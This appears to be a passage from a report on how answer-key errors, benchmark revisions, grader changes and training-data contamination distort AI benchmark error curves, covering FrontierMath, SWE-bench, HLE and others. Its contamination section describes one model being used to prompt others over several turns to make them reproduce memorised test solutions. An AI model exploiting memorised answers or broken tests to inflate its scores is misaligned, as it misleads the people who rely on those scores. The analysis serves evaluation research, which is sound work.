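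BIRD's leading systems have reported accuracies above 80%. If 37% of the test keys were wrong too, the label-error formula implies that these systems would have to match at least 46% of the faulty keys. Some of those matches would be harmless, because a badly written query can still return the right result on a particular database, but only BIRD's maintainers can find out how many are not.

### Word senses and the favouritism objection

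Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which of the many dictionary senses of a word like "call" fits a sentence. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, corrected a standard benchmark of 4,917 items that an earlier team had revised once.

The team used eight variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to select items for review, choosing the 363 where at least six variants' answers conflicted with the label. Three professional lexicographers then independently chose a sense for each item, without seeing which one was the old label or a model's choice. A sense needed two votes. The lexicographers changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. The team removed the other 56 items because the reviewers found no suitable sense or chose three different ones.

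The team then scored the same stored predictions against all three versions of the key, so any movement comes from the labels alone. Converted to error rates on the 4,861 remaining items:

| System | Original key | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.6% | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.4% | 8.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| SANDWiCH (specialised system) | 13.4% | 13.9% | 14.8% |
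| ConSeC (specialised system) | 18.2% | 15.8% | 15.1% |

SANDWiCH has the lowest error on the original key, Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first revision and GPT-5.5 on the second. None of the three large models would set a new record after SANDWiCH if the best result so far were tracked with the original key. With the second revision, all three have about a third of SANDWiCH's error.

The obvious objection is that GPT-5.5 helped to choose the items and then came first. Labels could change only where its variants disputed them, so the procedure resembles an audit of GPT-5.5's own failures. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that this gives large language models an advantage, and they offer three replies:

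- Models from other companies gained nearly as much from the second revision: 3.3 points for Claude Fable 5 and 2.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 3.8 for GPT-5.5.
- Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection was over, so it cannot have influenced which items the lexicographers saw.
- GPT-5.5's lead over the other two is within chance. Its advantage over Claude Fable 5 is 0.39 points, with an interval of −0.14 to 0.95.

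These replies deal well with the charge that the new key favours GPT-5.5 over its closest rivals, but less well with the broader charge that the key favours language models as a group. Models trained on similar text may share mistakes, and nobody checked the items where GPT-5.5 agreed with a wrong label. The lexicographers' screen also highlighted senses that earlier annotators or the automated systems had considered plausible, which may have influenced some choices. If lexicographers reviewed a random sample of a few hundred of the 4,554 unexamined items, the results would show how many shared mistakes remain. An earlier audit of TACRED, a benchmark for extracting facts from text, included a control sample of this kind.

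### Items with no single right answer

Some items have several defensible answers, and no correction of the key can make one of them the only right one. If a share a of the items have m equally good answers and the key accepts one, a perfect system that picks among them at random has an error of

a × (1 − 1/m)

If 40 items in a 1,000-item test each have two valid answers but the answer key accepts only one, a system that picks between them at random will be marked wrong on 20 of those items on average, which adds two percentage points to its error rate. A system that has learned which answers the annotators prefer can avoid these errors without being any better at the task.

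Such items are common. One BIRD question asks which active district has the highest average score in reading, which could mean the district with the highest-scoring single school or the one with the highest average across its schools. Guo also looked at VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures with ten human answers for each. The official answer is the most common one, but in a sample of 50,000 questions, 19% had an official answer that fewer than half of the people had given. The same was true of 66% of the questions that six models all failed.

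Auditors disagree about whether ambiguity counts as an error, which helps explain why published error rates for BIRD's development questions range from 7% to more than 50%. Anyone choosing a value for w should check what the auditors counted.

Each way of handling an ambiguous item changes the error rate:

**Removing it** usually makes the test easier, because people and models tend to struggle with the same items.

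**Rewriting an ambiguous question** gives it one answer but also makes it a different question. One physics problem asked for the energy of a magnetic system but did not specify which of two conventions to use, and their results differ by a factor of four. The reviewers working with Ansari added the missing equation.

**Accepting several answers** leaves the question unchanged. But the key may come to include only the alternatives that today's systems give, so a later system that gives another reasonable answer is marked wrong.

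**Scoring in broader categories** ignores distinctions that experts can't reproduce. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related word senses, GPT-5.5's error fell from 4.4% to 1.3%, so most of the answers marked wrong had confused senses that are nearly the same. The team developed the main grouping itself, but three public groupings also raised accuracy on the difficult items.

### Who may correct the key

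It is no longer safe to assume that the people who write a benchmark's answers know more than the systems being tested, though this was true for most of the history of benchmarks. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and programming tools, got 49 of them right. Chandra and colleagues conclude that some leading models may already outdo the best human researchers at concrete calculations. On a 50-problem test, each wrong answer key can add two percentage points to the error rate, so two wrong keys could raise the model's recorded error from 2% to 6%.

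Suppose a system is wrong on 2% of problems and the key is wrong on 6%, independently of each other. Only the key is wrong on 5.9% of problems, and only the system on 1.9%, so the key is wrong in about three out of four disagreements. The person who wrote the answer is therefore a poor choice to settle them. The system's answers can't settle them either, because replacing the key with the system's answer at every disagreement would make its measured error rate zero, however many problems it got wrong.

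Agreement among models doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong. Zhou and colleagues calculate that four models, each right 65% of the time, would all be wrong in the same way in at most 1.5% of cases, but this holds only if their mistakes are independent. Repeated answers from one model are even less independent than answers from different models. On a PHYBench problem about light passing through two slits, GPT-5.6-Sol used a wavelength in all four attempts despite instructions in the question to leave it out.

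People can settle a dispute over an answer key with a reason they can check, even if they didn't find it themselves. A physicist who overlooked a wrong sign for months can recognise it in a minute once someone points to the line. A numerical test or a query run on a small made-up database can also reveal an error. It therefore seems reasonable to let anyone challenge the key, including the system under test, but to change it only after a check that doesn't depend on the challenger's authority. The new key should then apply to every system's answers.

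This works for physics and databases, where the right answer doesn't depend on what experts think. But the sense of a word in a sentence depends on how people use and understand it, so the majority opinion of lexicographers is about as good a standard as exists, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a model to do better than they do.

After the final runs on TheoPhysEval, an automated analysis found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions. Chandra and colleagues widened the key to accept the conventions that the tested systems had used, and they warn anyone repeating the test that other ambiguities may remain. Some of the specialists had also used AI tools to solve their own problems. If a model and the specialist it helped made the same mistake, the model's answer would be marked correct, and no disagreement would prompt anyone to recheck it.

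## When a benchmark is corrected, reissued or retired

Once an audit has found enough faults, a benchmark's owner can repair it and issue a new version, or developers can move to another test. Either way, the scores before and after the change come from different tests. A curve that joins the two sets of scores can show a large drop in error that no system achieved.

### FrontierMath, version 2

For a year and a half, published estimates of the share of faulty FrontierMath problems were far too low. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample had found mistakes in about 5% of problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) puts the estimate from the original release at 7%, and in October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. On 11 May 2026, a notice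 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

Version 2 followed on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's changelog gives the numbers, from which the last row follows:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
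| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

An unlucky subsample can't explain the early estimate of 1 in 20. If 42% of all problems had faults and reviewers noticed every one, the chance of finding at most one in a sample of 20, the smallest that gives that estimate, would be about 1 in 3,500. Careless later additions don't explain the difference either, because Tier 4, the expansion set, has a slightly lower share of faults than the rest.

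Most likely, the second reviewers missed most of the mistakes. The share of faulty problems that a review finds is

share found = true share × chance of noticing a fault

If 42% of the problems were faulty and reviewers found only 5%, they would have noticed about one faulty problem in eight. That is believable for problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve, especially since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". A reviewer can follow a persuasive solution and miss a small error that changes the final number.

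In 2024 models were also too weak to help check the answer key. The best ones solved less than 2% of the problems, so an answer that differed from the key was almost certainly wrong. By spring 2026 the best models matched the key on about half of the problems, and the answers that differed had become worth investigating.

The underestimate also affected Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis of what models could do, which pooled 127 runs of various models on Tiers 1–3 and found that they had solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%, at least once. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run, 45% at least once in 16 runs and 46% in 32, so repeating the test brought fewer and fewer new solutions. Epoch AI estimated that all existing models together could solve at most 70% of the problems, allowed 10% for faulty problems and concluded that the models probably could not solve the other 20%.

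But 43% of the problems in these tiers turned out to be faulty, leaving 57% sound, the same share the models had solved. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because models sometimes match a faulty key and had probably not solved every sound problem. However, many wrong keys create the same plateau as a limit on ability, and repeating the runs doesn't reveal which is the cause.

The next table has scores on both versions. The version 1 scores for Tiers 1–3 come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and the Tier 4 score for GPT-5.4 Pro comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI published the scores for Claude Fable 5 with the new version, and Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives both scores for GPT-5.5.

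| Problems | Version | Model | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Tiers 1–3 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| Tiers 1–3 | 1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Tiers 1–3 | 1 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Tiers 1–3 | 2 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 13% |
| Tier 4 | 1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 62% |
| Tier 4 | 1 | GPT-5.5 | about 35% | about 65% |
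| Tier 4 | 2 | GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Tier 4 | 2 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 12% |

GPT-5.5's accuracy on Tier 4 rose from 35% to 72.5%, although the model stayed the same. The corrections alone can barely explain this rise. Tier 4 originally had 48 private problems, so 35% means 17 correct answers. It now has 41. If all 17 correct answers were on unchanged problems, and the model then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have 29 out of 41, or 70.7%. The reported 72.5% is 29 out of 40, so one problem may have gone unscored. Either GPT-5.5 solved every corrected problem, or it solved some unchanged ones that it had missed before, through luck or different settings.

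According to Epoch AI, models rank similarly on the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath, but all of them score higher on the corrected one. The faults therefore distorted the scores much more than the ranking, whereas faults in the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD substantially changed the ranking.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task programming benchmark, and published the results in February 2026. It ran its model o3 on the tasks 64 times and picked the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these tasks independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which is 82 tasks:

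- In 49 tasks, the tests insist on details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests check features that the description leaves out. One task comes from a code change that fixed three bugs. The description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three.
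- The other 7 tasks have miscellaneous faults.

These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A system that solved all the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the record of 80.9% at the time.

A score of 80.9% means an average of 95.5 failed tasks. If the record holder failed all 82 flawed tasks, only 13.5 of its failures were on the 418 others, an error of 3.2% on those tasks. But models do pass some of the flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If the record holder also passed 31 of the 82, 51 of its failures were on flawed tasks and 44.5 on the rest, an error of 10.6%. The remaining error due to the model itself could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 11%, while the raw curve shows 19.1%.

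The 59.4% doesn't apply to the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests evidently accept at least some reasonable solutions. The tests may still accept incomplete fixes, which an audit of failures cannot reveal. A newer model may also fail some tasks that o3, an older model by then, consistently solved, and nobody checked whether the model or the tests were at fault in those cases.

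### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It lowers the error rate without making the model better at new tasks. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to contamination because its tasks come from public software projects whose websites and release notes discuss the fixes.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model. The hidden tests for one task, based on the web framework Django, require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

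OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task. GPT-5 had the solution and 15 turns to get the other model to output what it had memorized. One AI judge rated how much specific information the other model's answers contained, and another checked the strongest cases for signs that GPT-5 had given the answer away.

All three models had memorized details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a fragment of one task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the code change and its line numbers.

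This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores. OpenAI writes that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no rate. A model can also memorise a fix that it could have worked out unaided, so removing every memorised task would overcorrect.

A benchmark's owner can get closer to a measurement by keeping some items or their answers secret from a developer. On version 1 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on the rest:

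| Problems | OpenAI has access | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Contamination would raise the figures in the middle column. They are higher in Tiers 1–3 but lower in Tier 4, and Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The many faulty problems in version 1 could also have been unevenly divided between the two parts.

Another approach is to use unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* (2026) describes a set of 68 problems that had no known solution as of August 2026. Once solutions appear, Epoch AI can leave out problems whose solutions were published before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. The set will shrink over time, so each new comparison will also need new error rates for the older models, which can be recalculated from item-by-item records.

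### SWE-bench Pro, the replacement

In the February audit, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic programming tasks. OpenAI's contamination check had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro than in Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a second audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

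This audit began with all the tasks instead of a list of failures. Software analyzed the instructions, the tests and several model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task before seeing the software's analysis.

| | AI agents and a researcher | Engineers |
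|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share with tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The last row covers tests that accept incomplete solutions, which makes the reported error too low. Both counts of broken tasks may be too small, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the software did not flag.

The counts also show that the record score on SWE-bench Pro includes passes on broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 144 failures. Even if all of those were on broken tasks, the leading model passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks in the agents' count, or 105 of the 249 in the engineers' count. Lenient tests can account for about 30 of these passes by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. That leaves at least 26 to 36 passes on tasks with other faults, such as requirements missing from the description. The model may have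 guessed what the tests required, or it may have seen the original code.

The curves for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro now both end without a successor. Their last points are close, at 80.9% and 80.3%, but the similarity is meaningless because the two benchmarks have different tasks and different faults.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all of them in two stages.

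1. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the worked solution that came with it. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and their answers served as a warning sign when they differed from the key. In-house experts then accepted an item only if they found nothing wrong with the question or the answer. This left 668 verified items.
2. For faulty items that seemed repairable, two teams of experts proposed corrections independently, and AI models suggested more. In-house experts chose or combined the proposals, keeping changes small and preserving what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised items.

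The remaining 689 items are "uncertain" because the experts could not agree or lacked the necessary knowledge. The team published each item with a note on what kind of specialist could settle it.

It would be wrong to conclude that 1,143 of the 2,500 answer keys were faulty. Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores. The number that matters can be estimated from the results, because

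gain on the full set = share of items changed × gain on the changed items

GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set and 38.04 on the items whose question or answer had changed. Dividing the first gain by the second implies that the changed items make up 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models. This agreement suggests that the "full set" still includes the uncertain items with their old answer keys.

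The scores below are for questions without images, averaged over five attempts and converted to error rates:

| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.6% | 51.8% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.1% | 53.2% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0% | 61.2% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 70.0% | 61.8% | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.1% | 63.6% | 11.5 |
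| Grok 4.1 | 80.1% | 71.0% | 9.1 |

Zhai and colleagues put the average gain at 7 to 10 points. The models rank in the same order in both columns, apart from the tie.

That tie looks like a copying mistake, because Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking have identical original scores on both the full set and the revised items. In the text, the team gives the Qwen model's gain as 8.92 points instead of 8.20, which would make its original error 70.7% and bring its share of changed items to 26%, like the others.

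The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but nothing in the results suggests favouritism. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained about as much as its rivals on either figure. It is less clear that all the new answers are better. One item concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. It asks for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because rounding on real hardware makes the two runs differ slightly. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is right for the algorithm, but an engineer who has measured the rate on hardware might still prefer the old answer.

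Leaving out the uncertain items would make the test cleaner but change its mix of subjects. Among the items that failed the first stage, the experts were unsure about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the questions in physics, engineering, the humanities and a mixed category, but they considered more than 92% of the questions in mathematics and biology valid. A version without the uncertain items would therefore lean towards mathematics and biology and favour models that are strong in those fields.

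### A change of grader

A benchmark can also change when the questions and answer key stay the same but a different program marks the answers. Omni-MATH has 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and an AI model called Omni-Judge decides whether an answer is equivalent to the key. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) presents a revised version, Omni-MATH-2, which edits 647 of the problems and sets aside 247 that such a grader cannot mark, such as requests for a proof.

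They then marked the same answers from five models with both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8% of the total. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. Excluding cases where the problem or its key was faulty, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, Gemini 3 Pro moved to first place. On the hardest problems, the switch raised one model's accuracy by 12 points and lowered another's by about 4.

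A better grader can still mark correct answers wrong if it follows a faulty key. One problem requires finding all pairs of whole numbers with a certain property, but the key lists only four pairs and omits others, such as (9, 2). GPT-5 gave the complete answer, and GPT-5 mini, the grader, marked it wrong because it had been instructed to trust the key. A curve for such a benchmark should show the grader's name and version next to each score, along with the version of the questions.

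### Joining the old version to the new

The most reliable way to join results from two versions of a benchmark is to rerun the old models on the new version with the same settings. Epoch AI did this for a selection of notable models, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts the institute's announcements. For a best-so-far line, the models to rerun are those that set records and any that came close.

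If only the answer key or the grader has changed, rescoring stored answers is cheaper than rerunning the models and adds no random variation. A reworded question has to be rerun, because the stored answers respond to the old wording. The changelog for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* has an example of each from January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI rescored the existing answers, and five model configurations gained a point. Another problem had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10%, and two configurations solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro gained a point from each correction, which raised its score on the 48-problem test by 4.2 percentage points.

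A simple limit shows which models need another look after a small correction. If c of N items change, one system's score can rise or fall relative to another's by at most

2c ÷ N

A correction changes the gap between two systems most when every changed item turns from wrong to right for one system and from right to wrong for the other. If one problem in 48 changes, the gap can change by at most 4.2 points, so a model further behind the record than that cannot overtake it. Version 2 changed 19 of Tier 4's 50 problems, which raises the limit to 76 points, so almost any model could in principle have moved past any other.

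When neither a new run nor stored answers are available, the remaining option is to estimate the shift from models with scores on both versions:

estimated new error = old error − average fall among the models tested on both

One way to test this method on the HLE results is to estimate each of the seven models' HLE-Verified scores using only the other six models. The estimates miss by about 1.2 points on average and by 2.9 points at worst, for DeepSeek-V3.2. That is accurate enough to show the general course of a curve, but too rough to decide whether a record set by a small margin stands.

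### A join for FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a harder case, because the shift is much larger and GPT-5.5 is the only model in the table above with Tier 4 scores on both versions. Its error fell from 64.6% (31 of 48 problems) to 27.5%. There are at least three ways to apply this fall to other models:

- subtract the same 37.1 points
- multiply the old error by the same ratio, 27.5 ÷ 64.6 = 0.43
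- move the log-odds by the same amount, −1.57

The table uses version 1 scores from Epoch AI's old page, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and the GPT-5.4 announcement. The last three columns are estimates of each model's error on version 2.

| Model | Error on version 1 | Same points | Same ratio | Same log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 62.5% | 25% | 27% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 68.8% | 32% | 29% | 31% |
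| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 44% | 35% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 97.9% | 61% | 42% | 91% |

The three methods give nearly the same estimate for GPT-5.4 Pro, whose old score was close to GPT-5.5's, but their estimates for Grok 4 are as much as 49 points apart. Grok 4 solved 1 of the 48 old problems and missed some of the others because of technical failures. The ratio implies that it would solve 58% of the corrected set, which is hard to believe. Log-odds give the most believable figure here, though these data don't show that it is right.

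If a chart goes from GPT-5.4 Pro to Claude Fable 5 without a join between the two versions of the benchmark, the error falls from 62.5% to 12%, a drop of 81%. If it starts instead from GPT-5.4 Pro's estimated 26% on version 2, the drop is about 54%. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of the apparent drop comes from the new version. The 54% estimate is rough, since sampling error alone is about 7 points for an error of 27.5% on 40 problems, but it is far closer to the real improvement than 81%.

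The method breaks down when developers have withdrawn the old models from service. The models still available tend to be recent and strong, so a shift estimated from them has to be extrapolated to much weaker models, where the three columns disagree most. If the problems are private, outsiders cannot do the new runs even for models they can still use. Rescoring is also impossible if nobody stored the old answers.

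In that situation it is better to break the line, ending the old series at its last score, starting a new one on the corrected version, and labeling both. The chart loses some continuity, but readers can still compare models within each part. An estimated stretch may be worth drawing as a dashed line if at least a few models have scores on both versions and the caption names those models.

### Changelogs and copied charts

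Version numbers help a chart's maintainer notice that a benchmark has changed, and they should also cover changes that leave the questions the same. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem on FrontierMath, raised the benchmark's version number from 1.0 to 1.1.0, and reran a selection of recent, high-performing models. Such a change can move a score by more than the typical margin of a new record. In an earlier experiment by Epoch AI, GPT-5's accuracy on Tiers 1–3 had risen from 25% to 29% with the larger allowance. GPT-5 had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems, so at least one of the four points was probably luck.

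The old FrontierMath page is still online under the label "v1, old", with its own changelog, so someone who copied a score in 2025 can find out which test it belongs to. The changelog for version 2 gives only the number of corrected and removed problems, since most of the problems are private, so an outsider can't recalculate an old score by leaving out the faulty problems.

Our World in Data, which publishes charts on global trends for general readers, uses Epoch AI's scores in its chart *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). The chart's metadata were last updated on 1 August 2026, seven weeks after version 2 of FrontierMath came out, but they still describe a benchmark of 350 problems, 300 of them in Tiers 1–3. They also give 11 June, the day before the release, as the date on which the site last fetched the data. The latest result in the chart dates from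 May, and Claude Fable 5 is not among the models.

The chart therefore avoided the worst mistake, adding version 2 scores to the end of a version 1 line, though the timing suggests that this was luck. In August the curve was consistent, but it stopped near 50% accuracy when the best model had reached 87% on the corrected problems. The description also didn't mention that 42% of the original problems had needed correction or removal. The next download could have mixed the versions by replacing the scores of the models that Epoch AI had retested and keeping the old scores for the rest. A column for the benchmark's version, with a check that stops the update when a new value appears, would prevent that.
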